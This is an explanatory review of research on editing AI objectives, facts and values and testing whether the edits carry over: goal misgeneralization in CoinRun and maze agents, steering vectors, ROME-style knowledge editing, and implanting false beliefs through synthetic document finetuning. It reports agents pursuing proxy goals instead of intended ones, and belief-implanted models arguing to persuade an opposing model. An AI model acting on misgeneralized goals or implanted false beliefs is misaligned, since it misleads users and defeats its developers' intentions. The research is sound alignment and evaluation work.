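# Does an Edited Objective Carry Over to New Environments and Tasks?

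## What it means to edit an objective and test it elsewhere

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically over many examples until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The trained network may play a game, control a robot or answer questions. Nobody has written down what goal it will pursue in situations its training didn't cover, and this goal can differ from what its makers intended.

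Some researchers have tried to change a trained network's objective by directly altering some of its internal numbers. Several of these edits work well on the inputs where researchers found them. But researchers need separate evidence to know whether the new objective still holds in another maze, a different task, a reworded question or a second language.

Defined behaviourally, a system's objective is the outcome it keeps steering toward as circumstances vary. If someone moves the cheese in a maze and the mouse changes its route to reach it, then reaching the cheese is a good candidate for the mouse's objective. A system can have an objective in this sense without wanting anything or containing a description of the outcome. A single run is not enough to identify the objective, because many objectives fit any one endpoint.

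Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a formal version. They take a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did, and compare two probabilities. The first is the chance that something pursuing a reward would have produced the trajectory, averaged over a range of possible rewards R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the plausibility of each reward before anyone has seen the behaviour. The second probability, p_dev(τ), is a similar average over "devices", which are fixed rules for acting that need not aim at anything. If p_agt is larger on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by p_agt(τ | R) · η(R). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably walked to the place where the goal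 used to be, and 0.0674 when it got stuck after its starting square changed. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers change the surroundings and watch where the system goes.

### Two objectives that look the same in training

The main use of that formalism was to define goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in simple video games, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward.

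In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore produced the same behaviour and rewards, and more training levels of this kind could not have distinguished them. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging competently. The intended objective was to get the coin, but the behavioural objective, meaning the one that fits what the agent did, was something closer to moving right.

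Even the agent's score in the changed levels can be misleading, because the coin often lies in the path of anything that moves right. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come from dodging hazards better.

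"Moving right" was also a hypothesis, since the agent might have been heading for the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different proxies for the coin. Reading a goal from one component and editing it there may therefore not change what the agent does, because that component may not govern its behavior.

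The same paper describes three more agents:

- A mouse trained with cheese always in the top-right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line, and then offered a yellow gem and a red line, went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, went out of its way to collect every key once keys outnumbered chests two to one, although half of them were useless.

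Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. When Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The original agents had also trained on a great variety of levels without learning to do this, so the variation had to separate the coin from the right-hand end.

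### What researchers change

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called activations, for the next layer. The activations change with every input, while the weights used to compute them stay fixed.

In networks that process images, the activations in a layer usually form a stack of grids called channels, each somewhat like a coarse map of the picture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the maze networks that Langosco's group had trained. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations in all.

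Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The model predicts the next token from the final values. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token.

An edit is a deliberate change to activations or weights, meant to alter what the system pursues or how it behaves. The edit's target is the outcome or behaviour the researcher wants. The most common edit in language models adds a steering vector, which is a fixed direction in activation space. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built one from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding this vector changed a model's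 continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so later work averages over many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used two-option questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows a trait, such as flattery of the user, and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

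v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without the trait)

While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an early account of the maze project, gives a toy example with two activations. Suppose a maze with cheese produces (1, 3) and the same maze without cheese produces (0, 2). The difference, (1, 1), is the "cheese vector". With α = −1, a later state of (4, 5) becomes (3, 4), and the network finishes its computation from there.

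Researchers can also set an activation by hand. Mini and colleagues raised a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to where they wanted the mouse to go.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts. The researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from Rome toward Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark.

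An edit to activations lasts only while someone applies it, but an edit to the weights affects every later run. Researchers edit weights by training the network further, by calculating a targeted change, or by copying selected weights from another version of the network.

### Why success on the discovery set is weak evidence

An edit's discovery set is all the inputs that a researcher uses to find, tune or select it. Some of the edit's success on this set comes from selection. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a full search of 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 candidate edits for each behaviour. They choose the best candidate on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another. This is the right precaution, because the best of 110 candidates tends to look better than it is on the questions used to choose it. Panickssery and colleagues compared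 layers on the questions they call held-out, so for the choice of layer those questions belong to the discovery set.

Testing on new questions removes the selection effect but may leave everything else about the test unchanged. Both teams tested their multiple-choice vectors on new questions in the same format that had produced the vectors. Hundia and colleagues report that accuracy for one trait in Google's Gemma 2 model, a preference for immediate reward, rose from 24% to 98%. They warn that conclusions from single-letter answers may not transfer to free text.

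The deeper difficulty, which CoinRun also showed, is that the same behavior can have different causes. Suppose that, in the maze where the researcher tuned it, an edit makes the mouse walk to the left-hand corner and ignore cheese on the right. The edit may have given the network a new objective. It may have kept the old objective but made the network compute as if the cheese were in the left corner. It may have strengthened a habit that happens to lead left in this layout, such as taking the second turning. Or it may only have made the next leftward step more likely.

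Testing under new conditions can distinguish a changed objective from other changes that produce the same behavior. If the mouse has only learned to take the second turning, that route leads somewhere else when the walls change. An edit that only pushes the next step in one direction fails at the first obstacle that requires a detour the other way. A false perception of cheese can send the mouse to a place, but it cannot make the mouse collect keys. The maze researchers asked whether subtracting their own cheese vector weakened the pursuit of cheese or only hid the cheese at one location.

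Steering may also carry over poorly because the researcher adds the same vector to internal states that differ between environments. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. Patching has a similar limit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that its results describe behaviour only on the range of prompts tested. An edit is context-bound if it works only in conditions like those of its discovery set.

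Failure in a new setting can also be ambiguous. An edited agent that wanders in a larger maze may have lost the new target, or it may never have been able to solve mazes of that size. Langosco's distinction between goals and capabilities applies to edited systems as much as to trained ones.

### Retargeting the search

Much of the interest in editing objectives goes back to a 2022 post by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth imagines having very good interpretability tools, which show what a network's internals do. He proposes using them to find the system's internal concept of the desired target and its internal search process, then pointing the search process at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

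The proposal assumes that the system has formed an internal concept that matches the target, such as "what the user intends", and that it has developed a general-purpose search, a procedure that can look for ways to reach many different ends. Together, these assumptions amount to a claim that the goal is separable from the search, so that the same search would work toward whatever goal someone substituted. If that is right, an edit should carry over to new environments with almost no extra work, because the system would plan toward the new target wherever it could have planned toward the old one. If the edit works only in some contexts, the goal may not be separable, or the researcher may have edited the wrong thing.

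Either assumption could fail. Wentworth acknowledges that someone still has to choose the right target, and says the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The sharpest objections came in the comments on the post and concern separability. Searching through every possible plan is too slow, so practical systems rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts for finding the plans worth considering. One commenter argued that these shortcuts are specific to the goal, so changing the goal would leave the system with the wrong ones. Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. His example was straight-line distance, which helps with finding a route through a maze whatever the start and end points. The same commenter asked what an edit should replace in a system that keeps giving its search new goals. Wentworth replied that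 one would retarget only the "outermost call", the top-level search, and let it set subgoals that serve the new target. The commenter accepted this as a possible design but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the domains in which they trained. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as an example of goal-specific shortcuts. Its search could in principle serve another aim, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its heuristics are specialised for winning, and its table of solved endgames would be useless for the new aim.

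Part of this dispute can be tested, starting with small agents. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) describes one prerequisite as locating the thing that "parametrizes the search", meaning the place where the network represents its goal, before trying to change it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports an attempt to find and change the goals of a network of about five million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researcher trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to predict what the agent would gather, craft or achieve next. The probes predicted this well, but so did probes that read only the game's raw observations, and adding the probes' directions to the activations as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

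Changing weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on narrow rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copies. The researcher interprets this as evidence of partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of a common slot that could hold any goal. That reading seems reasonable but tentative, because the failed probes are evidence against four kinds of goal information in a form that a linear classifier can read, and a slot could take some other form. The successful transplants were also tested in Craftax, the same game in which the copies were trained.

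## Edited facts and values: generality, locality and portability

Researchers who edit facts in language models have built tests that cover more than the question they edited. A fact is not an objective, but its consequences are easy to check. If a model is edited so that it names a university in Michigan as the place where a man studied, it should also name Michigan as the state he lived in as a student, even though nobody edited that answer.

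### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing means changing a fact stored in a trained model while leaving the model's other knowledge alone. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), and replace the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which later studies use as a standard comparison. One of the paper's examples replaces Seattle with Paris as the Space Needle's city.

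Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model retrieves a fact. Each layer of a GPT-style model has two main parts: attention, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, which hid the subject's identity from the rest of the network. They then restored single activations to their original values, a form of activation patching. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

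ROME therefore treats a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP produces a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce a vector v, the value, which carries information about the subject. The edit then takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the key at the last token, and average the results to get k\*.
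2. **Find the new value.** With the weights frozen, they search for a vector v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. **Write the pair into the weights.** They replace W with a new matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

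Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer now returns the Paris value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The matrix C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Using C in this way minimises the disturbance to the associations W already holds.

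This algebra also suggests that the edit can fail when the input doesn't name the subject, because the edit acts on inputs that produce a key close to k\*, and those mostly name the subject. A question about the landmarks of Paris doesn't name the Space Needle, so the edit may not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, which requires a second edit.

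Within those limits the method worked well. The team built a dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert, and tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. After a ROME edit, the new object was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the edit should have changed nothing, the old object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the edited prompt, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

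The layer to edit is also a tuning choice. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) cite earlier findings that noise-and-restore tracing scores are a poor guide to which layer will edit best. They tried every layer in three models and found that one fixed layer usually did nearly as well as picking the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, on a set of biographies, 82.6% of edits succeeded with the best fixed layer, 89.0% with the best layer for each fact, and 68.9% with the layer chosen by tracing. They picked the fixed layers using the test questions, which made those questions part of the discovery set. When they repeated the selection on separate proxy data, the chosen layers still performed well on unseen questions.

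### One edited fact, four measures

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for four properties of an edit. Let f(x) be the original model's most probable answer to a question x, and f\*(x) the edited model's. The edit pairs a question xₑ with a new answer yₑ. 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is an average over the set named beside it.

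- Reliability = E over the edited pairs (xₑ, yₑ) of 1{f\*(x) = y}
- Generality = E over N(xₑ, yₑ) of 1{f\*(x) = y}, where N holds equivalent questions, such as paraphrases
- Locality = E over O(xₑ, yₑ) of 1{f\*(x) = f(x)}, where O holds unrelated questions
- Portability = E over P(xₑ, yₑ) of 1{f\*(x) = y}, where P holds questions whose answers depend on the edited fact

Yao and colleagues call the second property generalization. In one of their examples, an edit changes the software engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The first and last questions below are theirs, and the other two illustrate the definitions.

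| Measure | Sample question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generality | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | University of Michigan |
| Locality | What university did Isaac Newton attend? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Ann Arbor (before the edit, Dublin) |

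Reliability, generality and portability use the same calculation on different questions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the questions. Locality instead compares the model's answers before and after the edit, so a wrong answer about Newton passes if the model gave the same wrong answer before.

To answer the portability question, the model must also know that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor, which the edit doesn't teach it. A model that lacks this fact will fail however good the edit is, much as an edited agent may fail in a maze that was always too hard for it. Yao and colleagues tried to remove such cases by keeping only questions whose linking fact appeared among the model's ten most probable answers. This filter is lenient, since a model that ranks Ann Arbor ninth passes it and may still fail the question for lack of knowledge.

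### High scores on paraphrases, low scores on consequences

In 2023, Yao and colleagues used these measures to compare editors on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. To test portability, they built three kinds of question from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. In 293 questions, they replaced the subject's name with an alias or synonym. In another 385, they reversed the relation. For example, after an edit making Babur the father of Nebaioth, they asked for Babur's son. The remaining 1,037, called one-hop questions, add a single step of reasoning, as the Ann Arbor question does. The first three columns of scores below come from the older tests on ZsRE, and all scores are percentages.

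| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Subject renamed | Relation reversed | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 90.2 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

MEND trains a second network to compute weight changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. SERAC and IKE don't change the model's weights. SERAC stores each edit in a memory and uses a classifier to identify questions that concern a stored edit, which it passes to a small separate model. SERAC scored very well on the older measures but under 20% on every portability test. Yao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the classifier's accuracy and the small model's limited ability.

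IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples of how to use such facts, so its scores give a rough idea of what GPT-J can infer when told the fact. On one-hop questions, IKE did only slightly better than ROME, which suggests that many of ROME's failures there came from GPT-J's weak reasoning. On reversed relations, IKE scored twice as high as ROME. GPT-J could evidently handle those questions, so ROME's lower score there is better evidence of a fault in the edit.

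Good generality doesn't guarantee portability. Models edited with T-Patcher, which adds a new neuron to the last layer for each error it corrects, correctly answered 96.7% of the questions with a renamed subject but only 3.1% of the one-hop questions. Locality also depended on the test. ROME scored 99.2% on unrelated trivia questions, but 50.4% when the edited statement was placed before a question about something else, because the model tended to repeat the new object where it didn't belong.

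### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences more systematically. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on the public database Wikidata and has three subsets: 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average. The questions cover six criteria, which the paper illustrates by giving the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

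- **Logical generalization:** Prince should now be listed as Carminowe's sibling.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- **Compositionality II:** Carminowe should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- **Subject aliasing:** Carminowe should also be a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson".
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
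- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother should be the same as before.

In the terms used above, the first four test portability, and the last two test locality on other facts about the edited subject.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the edited prompt, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. For GPT-2 XL, this left an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent facts, with 29% of their questions. Even with this favourable selection, the weight editors averaged between 38% and 66% across the models and subsets. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. It also scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, so changing one fact about a person often damaged other facts about them.

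In RippleEdits, accuracy on questions that used an alias for the subject was at least 86.8% in every setting, whereas ROME managed only 37.4% on GPT-J in Yao's study. The selection of questions may explain much of this difference. RippleEdits used an alias only if the model could already answer the question under that name, which favours well-known aliases.

The subject's popularity also mattered. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more connected facts, so an edit has more to update. Larger models did better under ROME, and the models tested were small by present standards, so these scores do not show how well current models would do.

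As a comparison, the team left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and random subjects, this scored 82.5% on average, compared with 48.7% for ROME. The model could work out many of the fact's consequences when the prompt stated it, but writing the fact into one layer's weights, as ROME does, didn't make it available for the same reasoning.

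In most failures, the edit had disturbed the related fact without updating it properly. Of 200 sampled questions that LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave the original answer to 20.5%, avoided answering 45%, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text for 34.5%. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical generalization as the hardest category of ripple effect.

### Letting the model answer freely

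Many of the near-perfect reliability scores depended on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer as part of the input and checks the model's prediction at each position. A user could never provide this help. Language models normally write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones already written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) points out that under teacher forcing, each prediction is independent of the model's own earlier output. In the Humphrey example, a model that would have begun with "Trinity" still gets credit for predicting "Michigan" after the evaluator has supplied "University of".

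In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited a model to correct the answers it had got wrong. The edited model then answered in its own words, and a second language model judged the answers. For Llama-2-7b-chat, six editors averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with the roughly 96% reported in earlier evaluations. Scores varied widely, with 61.1% for one form of fine-tuning, 58.5% for ROME and 1.2% for GRACE, an editor that attaches stored corrections to the model.

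Besides using teacher forcing, the older evaluations raised scores by cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. In an experiment with 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time. With a task instruction before the question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Under a stricter judge, letting the model stop on its own instead of cutting it off lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then contradicted it or kept repeating themselves. One model correctly answered "April 1st" when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then said that it ends on April 2nd. Others repeated a name over and over. Some of the lost points therefore reflect damage to the model's writing, and the model may still have retained the new fact.

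Paraphrasing the edited question lowered scores less than switching to free answers did. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 98.7% on the edited question to 86.5% on paraphrases under the older evaluation, and from 69.1% to 57.0% with free answers. Both drops are about 12 points, so most of the older evaluation's overestimate was already present in the score for the edited question.

Success rates were far lower after many edits. After 1,000 edits applied one after another, ROME's success rate with free-form answers was about 0.1% on all three models. The six editors averaged 9.3% across the models. Fine-tuning reached 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%.

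Even irrelevant text before a prompt can weaken an edit. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, used MEMIT to insert 200 facts into LLaMA2-7B together, then added such text to each test prompt. Accuracy fell from 98.5% without it to 84.2% with five tokens and 77.4% with 50. They trace the loss to interference between facts inserted in the same batch. Their own editor, designed to reduce that interference, kept about 90% of edits working when they inserted 10,000 at once, and it stayed accurate with up to 200 tokens of added text. The fragility therefore depends partly on the editor, and better methods can reduce it.

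Portability scores have also risen, though on an easier kind of test. *CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) tests edits that give household objects unusual uses. One edit changes a butter knife from a tool for spreading to a tool for tightening screws. The generality question is what one can use to tighten a screw, the locality question is about a chef's knife, and the portability question is what could replace a lost butter knife. After 50 successive edits to a three-billion-parameter Llama model, portability ranged from 0.76 for MEND to 0.90 for AlphaEdit, a newer editor that restricts its weight changes to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged. ROME scored 0.80.

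These figures are not comparable with ROME's 50.9% in 2023 because the CaseEdit questions are multiple-choice. The new answer is printed among five options, so a model can succeed by recognising an answer it would never have produced. The locality scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the unedited model a locality of 0.00, whereas an unedited model must score 1 under Yao's formula. Yang's free-answer study left out portability on the grounds that it concerns reasoning, so it did not test how the one-hop results would hold up under its stricter conditions. Yao and colleagues left editing across languages to others.

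### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

A different approach, called synthetic document finetuning, is to train the model on many documents that take the new fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit. They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim was true. A language model turned this description into about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Including the web pages kept the model from bringing up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

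They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a recent event that didn't happen. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it shows how far the tests went from the original statement:

- In downstream tasks, the model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe.
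- Questions about causal implications covered matters such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the baking temperature.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from general knowledge, included a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

Slocum and colleagues call all of this generality, but in Yao's terms it is portability, and the tasks are much further from the edit than a one-hop question. Except with the most implausible claims, synthetic documents and prompting both passed, and the claim shaped the model's code, recipes and estimates in most cases. AlphaEdit largely failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence facts to suit the method, though they also tried several variations and reported the best one.

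The success on causal implications is less surprising because the world descriptions included possible consequences of each claim, so some training documents may have stated conclusions that the model was later tested on. This is less of a concern for the coding tasks, which looked very unlike the training documents. The scores also leave out answers that the judge found to fit neither the true claim nor the false one.

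Prompting and training produced different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning also made little difference, as a Qwen model with an implanted belief kept it with up to 1,200 tokens of thinking.

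Even after this training, models used the most implausible claims in some contexts but not in others. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the two methods. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents while showing it the relevant facts in a marked part of the prompt, so that a user could later supply new facts there. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting an ordinary model. But the model abandoned them when it was challenged repeatedly, which did not happen with beliefs trained in with 10,000 documents each.

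### Editing values, personality and conduct

Slocum and colleagues worked only with isolated facts, and they say that safety applications may also need edits to values. Several groups have tried editing values by phrasing them as facts.

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, adapted the CounterFact format to moral judgments. Their triples consist of an action, a verb and a judgment. An edit might change the judgment in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "self-incrimination", or make cheating on an exam illustrate creativity instead of dishonesty. The dataset has more than 1,200 edits, divided among four ethical theories. For each theory, GPT-4 wrote 30 broad actions and ten narrower versions of each. Ripa and Davies applied ROME, SERAC, IKE and two kinds of fine-tuning to GPT-2 XL, and ran a smaller trial of ROME on Llama-2-7b. Some test prompts reword the action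 or the verb, and others describe neighbouring actions whose judgments should stay the same.

These prompts measure generality and locality for a phrase. They don't show whether a model that associates cheating with creativity would help a student cheat, or advise a teacher differently. Because of the dataset's structure, a researcher could run a wider test by editing the model's judgment on telling the truth and then asking it about a concrete case, such as being open in business dealings.

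Researchers have edited personality in a similar way. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, used psychological theories of personality to write statements in which the model describes itself, then edited those statements as if they were facts. They report that 12 edits were enough to bring a model's responses substantially closer to a chosen personality, according to both automatic and human evaluation. Another method, in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025), alters activations at successive layers using classifiers trained to recognise personality traits. It still worked when the user's prompt asked for the opposite personality. This is evidence that the edit can override an instruction, but not that the trait would carry over to a new task in which it ought to matter.

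Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the widest claim, in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. Their technique, behavior editing, changes either what an agent does in a moral scenario or how it judges an action. Their benchmark samples about 900 scenarios from existing collections, usually 100 at a time. The scenarios range from everyday etiquette to dilemmas with no clear answer, and some come from text adventure games. The main comparison covers a plain instruction in the prompt, a form of fine-tuning, and ROME. Efficacy, a measure of reliability, is whether the agent gives the target response in the edited scenario. Moral accuracy is how often its answers are right across wider sets of moral questions.

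Huang and colleagues report that edits succeeded in the targeted scenarios and could also raise or lower the agent's moral accuracy in other scenarios, including those from different datasets and with different kinds of moral question. However, the researchers turned each scenario into a written question and scored the agent's written answer. An agent's answer about what it would do is weaker evidence of its objective than what it does when it has the chance to act.

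It is also unclear whether the wider shift counts as a success. Under Huang and colleagues' formal definition, the agent must behave exactly as before on every input outside the edited set, so an edit to one scenario that changes answers to hundreds of others fails on locality. If the aim was to change the agent's values, the same result could count as portability. In the Watts Humphrey example, geography determines which answers should change, but nothing comparable determines how far a judgment about one lie should affect judgments about theft or loyalty. Anyone applying these measures to values or objectives therefore has to decide which answers should change before running the test.

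## How to build a held-out test for an edited objective

Generality, portability and locality need new definitions before researchers can use them to judge an edited objective. Generality means that the agent pursues its new target in new instances of the same task, such as a maze with different walls. Portability means that it pursues the target even when this takes different actions, such as fetching a key when the target is behind a locked door. Locality means that the agent's skills and unrelated behavior stay the same, so an agent that dodged obstacles before the edit should dodge them just as well afterward.

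There is no sharp line between generality and portability, because every new maze requires a somewhat different route. One workable rule is to count a test as portability when it requires a kind of action that the target never required in the discovery set.

An edited objective is harder to score than an edited fact because there is no single correct answer to look for. Many routes lead to the same target, and one step may bring the system closer to several targets. Researchers therefore have to score whole runs and count how often the system reaches the target. An unedited system will sometimes reach it by accident, so they also need to measure the rate before the edit.

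As with edited values, researchers must also write down beforehand what the edit is supposed to change. Suppose they edit an agent that seeks a red ball so that it seeks a blue box instead. It isn't obvious whether the agent should cross a dangerous room to reach the box, or whether it should go back to seeking the ball in levels that have no box. Researchers who settle these questions after seeing the results can count almost anything as a success. The written description should state when the system should pursue the new target and which behavior should stay the same.

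### Shifts from near to far

A good series of tests starts close to the discovery set and moves away from it one change at a time, so the researcher can tell which change caused a failure. The table gives a rough order for agents and another for language models. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so a new seed produces a new level by the same rules.

| Distance | Agent | Language model |
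|---|---|---|
| Nearest | New seed: the same generator draws different walls | New item: another question of the same kind |
| | New target position: a place the target never occupied in the discovery set | New wording: a paraphrase |
| | New size: a larger maze | New format: a free answer instead of a lettered option |
| | New objects: keys, doors or decoys | New task: writing code or giving advice |
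| Farthest | New task family: a different game with the same target | New language |

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes tests on the training distribution from tests in a new domain. In Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun, agents usually train on 200 level seeds and are tested on the full range. All the levels follow the same rules, so this tests only the smallest shift. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses 250 prompts to build each steering vector and 500 others to test it, and notes that this measures only generalization within one distribution.

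Success at that distance may not extend to changes that look trivial to a person. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a steering vector trained on 48,000 examples of a numerical task worked on new examples but failed when the same integers were spelled out as English words. The table's order is therefore a guess based on how people see the inputs, and a network may be more sensitive to a change near the top than to one further down.

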